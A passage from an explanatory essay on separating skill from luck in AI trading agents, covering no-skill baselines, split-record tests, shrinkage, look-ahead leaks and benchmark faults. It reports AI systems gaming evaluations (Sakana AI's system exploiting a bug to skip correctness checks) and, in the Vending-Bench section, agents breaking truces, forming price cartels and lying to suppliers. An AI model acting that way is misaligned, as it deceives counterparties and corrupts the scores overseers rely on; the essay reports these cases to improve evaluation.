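Claude Sonnet 5 did no better in the same test. Its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 and a deflated score of 0.18, and it lost 29% in the later period. Gencay also ran five shorter, 18-trial searches with GPT-4.1. All five produced similar strategies that later made between 26% and 33%, but their deflated scores were only 0.15 to 0.29. No model found a passing strategy in any of the experiments.

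That doesn't prove the strategies were worthless. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of new data to look convincing, even without a correction for searching. The five profitable strategies may have had some merit, although holding all the stocks made more than any of them. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and a stronger one might find better strategies.

Gencay's no-skill player is a reason for caution in treating profit as evidence of skill. In a separate test on 39 exchange-traded funds, a portfolio with random weights made 23% between 2017 and 2025 after trading costs, while the LLM's best strategy lost 21%.

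### What trading studies leave out

Few studies record enough to make these corrections. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 papers on LLM trading, selected to cover the main designs. They found none that corrected its results for the number of configurations tried or calculated a deflated Sharpe ratio. Readers can't calculate the ratio from the published averages, because the papers don't give the search history or the shape of the returns.

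The trading system FinMem shows how selection can enter a careful-looking study. Its developers ran five repeated trials and a significance test, but they also gave the agent whichever attitude to risk earned the most in the test period. Repeating the trials with that setting measures its random variation but doesn't remove the advantage of having chosen it using results from the test period.

Xu and colleagues explain how to count trials in such cases. Four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, and running each five times makes 60 runs. A researcher who picks the configuration with the best average chooses among 12 candidates, while one who reports the best single run chooses among 60, which raises the threshold from about 1.7 to 2.3 standard deviations of the candidates' scores. Single runs also vary more than averages, so the true difference between the thresholds is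 larger.

Other omissions make it hard to build a fair no-skill player. Half of the 14 papers to which the question applied reported nothing about trading costs. None explained how it handled companies that later disappeared from the market. If an agent chooses only among companies that survived, the no-skill player must choose among the same companies, or the agent gets credit for the researcher's hindsight. The review measures what the papers report, so we can't use it to determine how many of their results are wrong.

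### Building a no-skill player for one agent

When an agent's results don't fit any formula, an evaluator can simulate players who have no skill but face the same conditions. The main decision is which choices those players make themselves and which they copy from the agent, because copied choices no longer count as the agent's skill.

| What the no-skill player does | What an advantage over this player suggests |
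| --- | --- |
| Picks at random from all available bets | The agent is good at choosing events, odds or both |
| Picks at random from bets on the same day at the same odds | The agent is good at choosing events |
| Makes the agent's bets, with the stakes shuffled | The agent is good at deciding how much to bet |
| Uses the same model, but with news from another day | The agent makes good use of the news |
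| Buys and holds an index fund | The owner gains something by using the agent |

A no-skill player that closely matches the agent, such as one built from Wang's random swaps of stocks within a sector, is good for testing a narrow question. But one that copies every choice the agent makes will have the same record, so the comparison tests nothing. It is best to choose the no-skill player before seeing the results and to report comparisons with more than one.

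The comparison needs to account for the agent's bet sizes. Suppose the long-shot agent had staked 5 units on 20 of its bets and 1 unit on the other 180, and that two of its seven wins were on the larger stakes. It would have got back 750 units on 280 staked, a net return of +168%. A no-skill player with equal stakes needs at least 11 wins to match that and has a 0.25% chance of getting them. A no-skill player who copies the agent's stakes has a 2.4% chance of matching it. If the agent was the best of 20 that all staked this way, there is a 38% chance that at least one of 20 no-skill players with the same stakes would match it.

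Shuffling the stakes also tests whether the agent knew when to bet more. In 15% of shuffles, at least two of the seven wins fall on the larger stakes, so this record is weak evidence of that ability.

The rest of the simulation follows from the agent's situation:

1. Give the no-skill players the same starting money, opportunities and limits. If the agent stakes 8% of its bankroll, they should also stake 8% of theirs, not the amounts in the agent's record.
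2. Charge them the same costs, and match how often they trade. A random player who trades every day can lose so much in fees that almost any patient agent would beat it. Costs matter for the agent too: Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of the system TradingAgents in which the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 after costs.
3. Apply the same rules for stopping and bankruptcy. If the owner could end the test after a good week, the no-skill players' tests should end in the same way.
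4. Let all the players in a group face the same events. If the real candidates tend to make the same bets, the simulated ones should overlap to a similar extent.
5. Copy the selection. If the owner chose the best of 20 agents, simulate groups of 20 and keep only the best of each. Discarded versions, abandoned prompts and failed runs count as candidates if the owner could have chosen them.
6. Simulate about 10,000 groups. Count those whose best player did at least as well as the agent, add 1, and divide by the number of groups plus 1. Adding 1 keeps the estimated chance from being exactly zero just because the simulation was too short to produce a lucky enough player.

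## Testing whether success repeats

Comparing an agent with no-skill players still relies on the record that drew attention to the agent. Later episodes give a cleaner test. Some of the agent's advantage should return if the record came from skill, but if it came from luck, the new results should look like anyone else's.

### Splitting the record

An evaluator who already has long records for a group of agents can use them to test whether success repeats. The split-record test divides each agent's episodes into two halves, ranks the agents on each half, and measures how well the two rankings agree. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same in both halves, and 0 means the first ranking doesn't help predict the second.

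The test needs a group of agents, because we can't tell whether the long-shot agent has skill by splitting its record alone. Each of its seven wins in 200 bets is equally likely to fall in either half, whether its true win rate is 2% or 3%. A very uneven split could only suggest that the win rate had changed.

When wins are rare, skill produces only a weak correlation between an agent's early and later results. Suppose 10% of a group win 3% of their long shots and the others win 2%. The correlation between agents' wins in their first 200 bets and their next 200 is 0.08, and detecting it with the error rates used earlier takes about 950 agents. Agents that win at least seven of their first 200 bets will average 4.6 wins in the next 200, while the rest will average 4.1. A steep fall after a great first half is therefore normal even in a group that includes skilled agents, so the evaluator should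 check whether the early leaders stay slightly ahead of the rest.

Assigning alternate episodes to each half gives both halves similar conditions, so it tests whether the record measures anything stable. Splitting by date is a harder test, because the advantage also has to persist when conditions change. Either way, bets on the same event belong in the same half.

The test should also use a separate return for each half. Comparing an agent's halfway balance with its final balance is a mistake, because the final balance includes the first half's luck. If profits simply add up, the two balances would have a correlation of about 0.71 even among agents with no skill.

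### Ranks instead of raw returns

An ordinary correlation uses the size of each return, so one giant payoff can determine it. Suppose ten agents have evenly spaced returns and finish in the same order in both halves. Then the worst agent gets one enormous win in the second half. The correlation of raw returns drops from 1 to about −0.5, although the other nine agents are still in the same order. The rank correlation drops only to 0.45.

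The raw correlation can also be too high. If one agent has a giant win in both halves and the other nine finish the second half in the reverse of their first-half order, the raw correlation is close to 1 and the rank correlation is −0.45. If returns have a tail index of 2 or less, their variance is infinite and the raw correlation has no true value to converge to.

Comparing hit rates also limits the influence of a single win. It suits the long-shot bets, where all wins are equal, but it would not detect an agent's skill at making its few wins larger. Ranking by return keeps some information about the size of wins.

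### Turning a record into a forecast

The first section showed that if one agent in ten is skilled, seven wins in 200 bets raise the long-shot agent's chance of being skilled from 10% to about 21%, because the record multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 2.4. If only one agent in 100 were skilled, the same record would raise the chance from 1% to about 2%.

If the agent won seven of a second 200 bets, the probability that it is skilled would rise from 21% to 38%. If it won only three, the probability would fall to 10%, almost exactly where it started.

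The probability that an agent is skilled can also be used to forecast its return. An agent with a 21% chance of being skilled can expect 4.4 wins in its next 200 bets, a net return of about +10%, compared with +75% in its record.

There is a shortcut, called shrinkage, that works without listing every possible level of skill:

forecast = group average + B × (record − group average),

B = variance of skill / total variance of records.

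Korteweg and Sorensen give an example that makes the formula easy to check. Sixty firms make two investments each, and half of all the investments succeed. If every firm had a 50% chance each time, about 15 firms would have two successes, 30 would have one and 15 would have none. Suppose instead that there are 20 firms in each group. Results then differ between firms more than chance would explain, so some firms must have better prospects than others.

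These numbers fit firms whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The variance of skill is then 1/12 and the variance of the two-investment records is 1/6, so B is one half. A firm with two successes has a record of 100%, which the formula moves halfway back to the 50% average, so its next investment has a 75% chance of success. But only 70% of the firms with perfect records are in the most skilled third.

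For the long-shot group, differences in skill contribute 0.36 to the variance in wins and luck contributes 4.11, so B is 8%. The group averages 4.2 wins. The forecast after seven wins is therefore 4.2 + 0.08 × 2.8, or 4.4 again.

The formula is exact when skill and luck both follow bell curves, and in a few other cases such as the 60 firms. In other cases it can fail at the extremes. After 12 wins, it gives a forecast of 4.8 wins in the next 200 bets, but the full calculation gives 5.4. Heavy tails are a more basic problem because B depends on the total variance, which may be infinite. Korteweg and Sorensen used the formula to show how fast investors learn, but they modelled venture returns with a mixture of three bell curves because the returns are so lopsided.

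### When the best record is a warning

A better record doesn't always justify a better forecast, though shrinkage assumes it does. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed this in 2012 in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains their two models. In one, simulated agents of varying skill make repeated attempts, and each success raises the chance of the next. When this feedback is strong, the agents with the most successes are less skilled on average than those with somewhat fewer. This happens because average agents are common, and some of them succeed early by luck and then keep succeeding because of the feedback. Highly skilled agents are rare, and feedback can't help them much because they already succeed often.

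Suppose 10% of agents are skilled and succeed in 70% of their attempts, while the others succeed in 50%. Half of each group make ten independent attempts. For the other half, all ten results match the first, perhaps because an early success brings in customers who never leave. The evaluator can't tell which agents are skilled or which ones make independent attempts.

| Successes in ten attempts | Share of these agents who are skilled |
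| --- | --- |
| 7 | 20% |
| 8 | 37% |
| 9 | 58% |
| 10 | 14% |

Over 99% of the perfect records come from agents whose first result repeated. Ten successes from such an agent provide no more evidence than one.

Denrell and Liu's other model includes noise but no feedback. If luck varies much more than skill, a moderately good result may well come from skill, but an enormous one is more than skill alone could produce. Denrell's research summary, *Top performance and strategic opportunities*, similarly reports that a forecaster who correctly predicts an extreme event may have worse judgement than average, because people who overreact to weak signals make more bold predictions and so get more of them right.

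This reversal doesn't affect the long-shot agent as long as its bets are independent, because each extra win then raises the odds of skill by about half. But if some agents in the group place many bets on the same match, a very high number of wins may only be evidence that an agent bets this way.

Repeatedly removing the worst performers can raise the average skill of the survivors at first and then lower it, as Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show in *When More Selection is Worse*.

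Some evidence of this pattern comes from outside simulations. Oikofuge describes a 2023 study by Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, who linked the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men to their later wages. Scores rose with pay up to about 600,000 kronor a year, then levelled off and dipped slightly among the very highest earners. The test measured only cognitive ability, and top earners may well have had more of some other skill.

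### Venture capital firms repeat, but few records prove it

Mutual funds and hedge funds show almost no persistence in returns, but venture capital funds seemed to. Kaplan and Schoar (2005) compared each fund's return with that of the same firm's previous fund. According to *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2018), Kaplan and Schoar found a correlation of nearly 0.5 across private equity, and of 0.69 or 0.57 for venture capital, depending on the measure of return.

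However, firms usually raise a new fund long before the old one closes. Funds last about ten years, and two funds of the same firm overlap by around six years on average. A boom in those years lifts both funds, so the firm's returns look persistent even if its past returns don't predict its future ones. Korteweg and Sorensen used 1,924 completed funds from 831 firms to separate this effect from lasting differences between firms. Overlap accounted for 44% of the apparent persistence on average. When they compared only funds that didn't overlap, they saw no persistence, though that sample was small.

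The lasting gap of 7 to 8 percentage points a year from the first section already allows for overlap, so skill, or at least some lasting advantage, seems to exist. But for venture funds, that advantage made up only about 3.5% of the variance in returns. Under the shrinkage formula, a first fund that beats expectations by 10 points a year should raise the forecast for the firm's next fund by about a third of a point.

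Among venture firms with five past funds, those with a record in the top quarter had only a 37% chance of having an expected return in the top quarter too, compared with 25% for a firm picked at random. Even after 50 funds the chance would be 53%, and no firm in the data had managed nearly that many. The median venture firm had managed one. Korteweg and Sorensen estimate that investors would need to see at least 25 funds to identify a top firm with reasonable certainty.

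*Do You Get What You See in Private Equity?* extends their method to returns before fees and to individual deals. It finds a larger gap between the top and bottom quarters, 17 to 21 percentage points for funds, but the returns are still very noisy.

### What early success buys

Nanda and colleagues looked at single investments to find out where the persistence comes from. They counted an investment as a success if the company went public, and in a second version also if it was sold. Counting successes keeps a few giant wins from dominating the results, as they dominate returns in AngelList's data, but it can't detect skill at making the wins bigger. Their data cover American venture firms with at least 11 investments, made between 1961 and 2008, with outcomes up to 2016.

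About 20% of the investments led to a public offering. Each extra offering among a firm's first ten investments predicted an offering rate about 1.6 percentage points higher across all its later investments, an increase equal to 8% of the average rate. Roughly half of this came from where and when the firms invested, because the effect was only about 4% when investments were compared with others in the same year, state, industry and stage. The effect had largely disappeared by the 60th investment.

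The early successes seem to have depended heavily on timing. Nanda and colleagues replaced each firm's own early results with those of other investors' companies in the same segments, and these predicted the firm's later success about equally well. The firm had no stake in those companies, so a talent for picking or advising particular companies couldn't explain this. The early winners had no talent for picking segments either, since they chose no better than anyone else when they moved into new ones.

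Firms with early successes did change how they invested. They joined larger groups of investors, became more central in the industry's network, and put less of their money into first rounds, where a company's prospects are hardest to judge. Adjusting for these changes removed 57% to 74% of the persistence that remained within segments. Nanda and colleagues conclude that early success mainly brings access to better deals, because founders and other investors want to work with a successful firm.

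This evidence is indirect because the data don't show which firms had the chance to invest in which companies. A skilled firm would probably also become more central, so the adjustment may remove some of the effect of skill along with the effect of access. I still find the result on other investors' companies hard to explain by skill alone.

The evidence for skill looks stronger among founders. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, studied 8,753 founders of venture-backed companies, 708 of whom started more than one. They counted a company as successful if it went public or filed to do so.

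| Founder | Predicted chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Succeeded with the previous company | 30% |
| Failed with the previous company | 22% |
| First-time founder | 21% |

Experience alone made little difference, since founders who had failed did no better than beginners. Timing mattered a great deal here too, as 52% of the computer companies founded in 1983 went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. But unlike the venture firms, founders who had picked a good industry and year tended to do so again, even after allowing for differences between industries. Gompers and colleagues therefore treat timing as a skill.

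Gompers and colleagues also found signs that success attracts help. Founders with good timing went on to beat their peers in the same industry and year, but founders who had beaten their peers showed no better timing later. If one general talent explained everything, we would expect the link to run both ways. They suggest that engineers, customers and investors are more willing to back someone who has already won, which amplifies a modest difference in skill. The comparison includes only founders who raised venture money again, so we don't know how the others would have done.

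### Removing the advantages before the next test

Records alone can't separate skill from advantages that success has bought. The 60 firms show why. We explained their results by giving each firm a different, fixed chance of success. Now suppose that all 60 are identical, and that each firm's chance of success is

(1 + successes so far) / (2 + attempts so far).

Every firm starts with a 50% chance of success. One success raises its chance on the next investment to two thirds, and a second raises it to 75%. After two investments, on average, 20 firms have two successes, 20 have one and 20 have none. These are exactly the figures we got from differences in skill, and the two explanations predict the same results however many investments we observe.

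Persistence is therefore evidence of skill only if early wins can't bring later advantages. An evaluator can remove those advantages by restarting an AI agent without anything it has gained, whereas investors can't strip a venture firm of its reputation. If the 20 winners were agents restarted this way, about 15 would succeed on the next attempt if they were skilled, and about ten if their advantage came from past success.

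A fair restart resets several things:

- Capital. Every agent gets the same starting money and the same limits on its stakes. A richer agent can survive losing streaks that would bankrupt a poorer one.
- Memory. Notes, saved strategies and summaries of past trades go back to their original state.
- Reputation. The agent gets a new account, with no ratings, followers, regular customers or special terms from suppliers.
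- Help from the owner. An owner may give a winning agent a better model, more data or more attention, and these have to be the same for everyone.

Memory is the difficult case because what an agent learns from experience can be real skill. The evaluator can run two copies of the agent through the same new episodes, one with its memory and one without. If only the copy with memory does well, the memory is valuable and the owner should keep it. If neither does well, the earlier record probably depended on luck, on the agent's capital or reputation, or on conditions that no longer hold.

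A failure followed by a success may be stronger evidence of skill than two successes. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, study cases where early success makes later success easier regardless of skill. Suppose 60% of skilled agents and 40% of others succeed at first, and that any agent that does so then gets enough support to succeed again 80% of the time. A skilled agent is only 1.5 times as likely as another to succeed twice. If 40% of skilled agents but only 10% of others succeed after a first failure, a skilled agent is 2.7 times as likely to fail and then succeed. An owner who drops every agent after its first loss can't find out which ones would have recovered.

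### What persists in two trading fleets

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* covers enough agents to test whether success persists. Besides the 3,505 accounts described in the first section, it includes a second fleet of 500 to 600 user-created agents, followed from June to August 2026. These agents traded perpetual futures (bets on a price, with no expiry date), most of them with $10,000 of pretend money at live prices.

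Neither test found clear evidence that success repeats. The correlation between the agents' ranks in one period and the next was +0.018 (p = 0.93), and a second test on blocks of the record gave 0.07 (p = 0.118). If the first p-value comes from the standard test, it implies a comparison of only about 26 agents and a confidence interval from roughly −0.37 to +0.40. The second implies about 500 observations and an interval from −0.02 to +0.16. Both intervals include 0.08, the correlation expected in the long-shot group, where one agent in ten is skilled. So the fleet could contain a few skilled agents, but its rankings would not help an owner find them.

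The agents' habits did persist. Differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variance in leverage, the size of a position relative to the money backing it. These differences came from users' risk-slider settings and written instructions. When a user named a level of leverage, the agent's leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Market conditions hardly affected leverage, and the median was 5 in both calm and volatile markets.

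Liquidations were concentrated for the same reason. An exchange liquidates a position, or closes it, when its losses have used up the money behind it. Of 205 liquidations, 62% came from agents that followed price trends and had their trading-frequency slider at its highest setting, although these agents held about 11% of the positions. Trend-following agents with a lower setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

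A stable habit like this can make luck look like persistent skill. About 78% of the fleet's trades were bets on rising prices. If prices rise in both halves of a record, the agents with the most leverage will tend to rank near the top both times, but they will go from the top to the bottom if prices rise and then fall. The evaluator should subtract the return due to market exposure before ranking anyone, and compare agents over the same days. The researchers had to withdraw two claims that a particular group of agents was the only profitable one after checking which days each group had traded.

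They also compared agents with identical instructions, whose profits differed by about $3,500 despite there being no difference in skill. In three comparisons, moving an identical agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a gain into a loss or the reverse. Including such copies in a split-record test shows how large a gap between agents can arise by chance.

Agents that wrote to their memory more often tended to earn less (correlation −0.20). One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. If the evaluator had deleted only the written strategy before a new test, the agent would have restored it from its notes.

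Making the same choice repeatedly isn't a sign of skill. In a replay of recorded market situations, models chose a trade three times in each of 280 cases. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of the cases, while two Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. All three made choices that were close to chance in quality.

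## Checking how the big wins were made

An agent that can see tomorrow's prices, or that has found a fault in the program that scores it, will keep winning at least as reliably as a skilled agent, so a split-record test can't distinguish it from one. Someone has to look at how the agent made its money. This doesn't take long when the record is concentrated, as with the long-shot agent, whose entire gross return comes from seven bets.

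### What the agent knew before each win

The leave-out check shows which episodes to review first. The long-shot agent's seven wins are all the same size, so the evaluator should review all seven.

For each win, the evaluator rebuilds the situation just before the bet: the prompt, the account balance, the agent's notes, the available prices and everything its tools had returned. The evaluator also needs to know when each item became public. If the time is uncertain, Wang's trading benchmark assumes the later one, so a headline with a date but no hour is treated as public only from the end of that day.

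The next thing to check is the agent's stated reason, which should have been true at the time and should describe something that can happen again. Gemini 3's bet on America's oil reserve passes both tests, because it relied on the timing of an official count, and governments publish such figures all year. A win that depended on one takeover rumour may also have been a sensible bet, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will do next month.

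An agent may give a reason that is true but had no effect on its choice. In Wang's main comparison runs, 29% of the agents' decisions cited news, and when a bad headline appeared about a company whose stock they held, the agents sold the stock 31.4% of the time. When Wang hid the headlines, they still sold 31.2% of the time, apparently in response to prices. To test a stated reason, the evaluator can delete the cited fact from the prompt and see whether the agent still makes the bet.

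### Replaying the decision

With a saved copy of the situation, the evaluator can run the same decision 100 times with different seeds. Suppose one of the long-shot agent's wins came from a bet that closed at 3%, so it was worth 1.5 units before the match. In the replays, the agent chooses that bet only 30 times. The other 70 times it picks bets that closed at 2%, worth 1 unit each. The decision was therefore worth 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15 units on average. The agent was lucky to pick the better bet, and then lucky again when it won. (With 100 replays, the 30% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.)

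If the agent makes the same bet in all 100 replays, it has a stable method, though perhaps a bad one. Replays can't show whether the bet was good, because the match happened only once. Replaying losing bets and good bets that the agent passed up is also worthwhile, because otherwise the evaluator studies only the situations in which the agent happened to choose well.

The replay needs to use the original model version and the recorded tool results, with no internet access. A newer model's training data may include the outcome, and a live search could reveal it.

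### Hiding the outcomes from reviewers

A reviewer who knows that a bet won tends to find good reasons for it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked people to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to operate. People rated the same decision higher when it turned out well, even though the doctor had known the same things in either case.

For the long-shot agent, the evaluator could mix the seven wins with 14 losing bets from the same weeks and remove everything that reveals the results. Reviewers would then judge whether each price was too low, given what the agent knew, and afterwards guess which seven bets won. A reviewer guessing at random would get 2.3 right on average and five or more only about 2% of the time, so a reviewer who gets five or more has probably seen a clue to the outcome.

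A skilled agent's long shots lose 97 times out of 100, so its losing bets should rest on reasons as good as those behind its wins. The agent can therefore be skilled even if its winning bets are rated no higher than its losing ones. If the wins rest on a kind of information that appears in none of the losing bets, the evaluator should find out where that information came from.

### Information from the future

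A test has look-ahead when the agent, or the program that calculates its profit, uses information that did not exist at the time of the trade. This can happen when a test matches news to prices by date alone. American stock markets close at 16:00, and companies often publish their results shortly afterwards. If the test pairs a 16:05 headline with the 16:00 price from the same day, the agent can "buy" before the market has reacted.

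Wang measured the effect with a simple rule: buy for one day after a headline reports good results or a better outlook, and bet on a fall after a bad headline. The table gives the average gain per trade in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

| How the test matches news to prices | All trades | Headlines published after the close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By date, trading at that day's close | +32.0 | +103.0 |
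| By publication time, trading at the next opening | −6.7 | −8.3 |

The 178 headlines published after the close account for most of the difference. Someone who saw only the first row would have reason to invest in a rule that loses money.

The LLM agents gained less from the same fault. Wang let two models see the evening's headlines before deciding but filled their orders at the next opening price, and their returns did not improve. Their decisions about stocks with evening news beat the index by 0.53% over five days when measured from the earlier close, which could be chance (t = 1.5), and there was no gain when measured from the opening price. An evaluator therefore has to check both what the agent could read and the prices at which the test fills orders.

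Wang also built a direct check for leaks. It takes a finished run, replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, and rebuilds what the agent would have seen up to that day. If that view changes, later information had reached the agent. Wang planted 48 leaks, four kinds in each of 12 runs, and the first version missed 12 of them. It tested fixed days, but the agents decided only every fifth day, so it missed some one-day leaks that occurred between the tests. After Wang moved the tests to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms. For a record with a few big wins, the days to test are those when the agent made the winning decisions.

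### Memory of the test period

A model can also use information about the future if its training data include what happened next. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the real moves was 0.69. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, and its interval included zero. The 2022 correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for a small Llama model, so evaluators have to test each model separately.

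An agent may be able to recall an outcome without using it in a trade. Across 43 pairs of runs, agents that saw real company names and dates earned only 1.3 percentage points more than agents that saw aliases, and they also held more of the market. Showing GPT-5.6 Luna the names did not improve its forecasts either.

In KTD-FIN, the Chinese benchmark without news or company reports, hiding the names had a clearer effect on behaviour. Zhu and colleagues found that when one model could see the stock's real code, it recommended buying more because the company was a "defensive blue-chip", a fact that wasn't in the data. Given the same numbers with the code hidden, it declined to trade in all 25 cases. In another test, a model received only stock codes and its account details. It traded when the codes were real and kept all its money in cash when they were aliases. Memory therefore made it more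 active, but its trades on real codes lost 0.16% in the median case.

An evaluator can apply the same test to a single big win by replacing the company's name, shifting the date, rescaling the prices and replaying the decision. If the agent no longer makes the trade, the name probably mattered more than the data. The disguise also needs testing, because an unusual price pattern can identify a company. Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the stock and date behind 200 disguised examples. The best model named the right company in one of its five guesses about 10% of the time, and no model got both the company and the approximate date right more than 1.5% of the time.

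### Why statistics can't catch a leak

Gencay planted an extreme leak to test whether statistical corrections would detect it. One strategy received each stock's return for the following day. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the years used to design strategies and 51.5 in the later years set aside for testing. Holding all the stocks equally had a ratio of 1.15 in the design years. The deflated Sharpe ratio, one of these corrections, still gave the leaked strategy 1.00, the highest possible score.

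The correction worked as intended. It tests whether luck among many attempts could explain the result, and luck couldn't. Testing on later years didn't expose the leak because the later data contained it too. The strategy would have passed a split-record test or a comparison with no-skill players for the same reason.

As Gencay notes, a two-digit Sharpe ratio should make people suspect the data. But a low ratio doesn't rule out a leak. The headline rule's 32 basis points a trade could easily pass for a good strategy, and a record with one win from leaked data among 200 legitimate bets would look even more ordinary. Live trading removes this kind of leak.

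### Faults in the scoring

In February 2025 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced that its AI system had made some GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics chip) 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that one kernel with a reported speed-up of about 150 times was roughly three times slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory bug in the evaluation code that in some cases let kernels avoid the check for correct answers. The company also found other ways the system had exploited the benchmark, and said it would revise its results.

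Results inflated by faults like this gather at the top of a ranking. Suppose a system produces 1,000 kernels, and 990 of them have genuine speed-ups that average 1.2 times and never exceed five. A fault makes the other ten appear 100 times faster. Only 1% of the results are wrong, but they fill the top ten places and raise the average from 1.2 to about 2.2. A random sample of 20 kernels would have an 82% chance of missing all ten. This is a good reason to check the largest wins first.

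The evaluator should score the big wins again on new inputs, using a program that someone else wrote, and check that the results are physically possible. For a bet or a trade, this means matching each payout against the bookmaker's or exchange's own records and confirming that the agent could have bet or traded that amount at that price.

Less extreme scores can also hide faults. The programmer Simon Willison reports that OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. As Willison points out, OpenAI had an interest in criticising the test, because its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64.6% while a rival's model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 80%. That doesn't make the audit wrong. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70% on those alone, so at least 10 of Fable 5's 80 points come from broken tasks.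 The broken tasks that Fable 5 passed are the ones to read first.

### Broken truces and invented prices

An agent can also make real profits by doing things its owner would never allow. Andon Labs tells each agent in *Vending-Bench 2* that only its bank balance after a simulated year counts. The arena version puts several agents at the same location, where they can email, trade with and pay each other.

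In July 2026 three models competed there. The Japanese site TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. The agents could complain to the management, but every complaint got the same automatic reply and no action followed.

So the model that broke the most truces came second. TechRepublic also says Opus 5 earned its record average of $11,182 in the competitive game, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that as Opus 5's score from playing alone, so broken truces can't explain it.

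Refusing refunds saved Opus 5 little money directly. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, a difference of about $108 a game. If the reported balances are typical of the six games, Sol finished about $400 ahead despite paying more in refunds.

In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time, but it lied to suppliers. In one game, it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 per soda, when it was paying $1.35 and its current supplier had already refused to sell at $1.00. The new supplier matched the false price.

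Models often misremember prices, so reviewers need a rule for telling a lie from a mistake. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it deliberately invented the number. Reviewers can apply this rule to any agent whose full log is available.

GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, had the highest average in the September comparison, $15,515. This shows that a model can do well without lying, but not how much the lies earned for the models that told them. To estimate that, an evaluator could go back to the moment before the false quote, replace the quote with an honest email, run the rest of the year several times, and compare the final balances with those from replays that keep the lie. Before they see the profits, owners should decide which conduct disqualifies a win, because it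 is tempting to be lenient about a method that made a lot of money.

### Steady gains that hide a large loss

A record with no big wins can be just as misleading. Someone who sells the long-shot bets at their fair price gains 1 unit on 98% of them and loses 49 units on the rest. Even with no skill, this seller has a 36% chance of winning 50 bets in a row.

*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows how far a fund manager can take this. Suppose a fund has 100 units and cash earns no interest. The manager sells 105.26 contracts, each of which pays 1 unit if an event with a 5% chance happens during the year. Each contract sells for 0.05 units, so the fund receives 5.26 units and now has 105.26, exactly enough to pay every buyer. The fund gains 5.26% if the event doesn't happen and loses everything if it does.

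The manager repeats this each year with the whole fund.

| Years without the event | Total gain | Chance of this record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +5% | 95% |
| 5 | +29% | 77% |
| 10 | +67% | 60% |
| 20 | +179% | 36% |

The investors have no expected profit, because the growth multiplied by the chance of getting it is always 1. But if the contract pays the manager 20% of the profit after ten years, the manager has a 60% chance of collecting 13.4 units, or about 8 units on average. Delaying the bonus has reduced the expected pay of a manager with no skill, but hasn't eliminated it.

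An unskilled manager can imitate a skilled rival's good and bad years, so the returns need not look suspiciously smooth. Suppose the rival can expect to grow a fund by 5% a year. If fairly priced options are available for any pattern of payoffs, the unskilled manager can trade them so that each year the fund has a 1/1.05 chance of drawing its return from exactly the same distribution as the rival's, and otherwise loses everything. The chance of surviving ten years is (1/1.05)^10, or 61%, and the surviving records look just like the rival's. Any test that uses only returns and approves 80% of skilled managers must therefore approve at least 49% of these imitators.

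Foster and Young proved that no payment scheme based only on past returns can reward skilled managers while keeping out unskilled ones. They concluded that postponing bonuses or clawing them back after later losses won't solve the problem unless investors can also see what the manager holds.

The result is most troubling for modest gains. An unskilled player who makes only fair bets has at most a 1/M chance of multiplying the starting money by M, so the chance of reaching ten times the starting money is at most 10%. For the long-shot agent's 75% gain, the limit is 1/1.75, or 57%. The earlier figure of 11% applies only to players who have to make 200 equal long-shot bets. An unskilled player who can choose any fair bet could reach the 57% limit by staking everything on a single bet that pays 1.75 times the stake and wins 57% of the time.

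An AI agent's owner has an advantage over a fund's investors because the log records every position. For each position, the evaluator should calculate how much the account would lose in a very bad week and in the worst case, and check whether the agent earns its steady income by taking that risk.

### Scores that are harder to manipulate

Selling insurance against rare events can raise a Sharpe ratio for years. Managers can also raise it by taking less risk after a lucky start, which gives the good months more weight. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, designed a score that doesn't reward either trick on average:

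Θ = ln(average of [(1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ)]^(1 − ρ)) / ((1 − ρ) × Δt).

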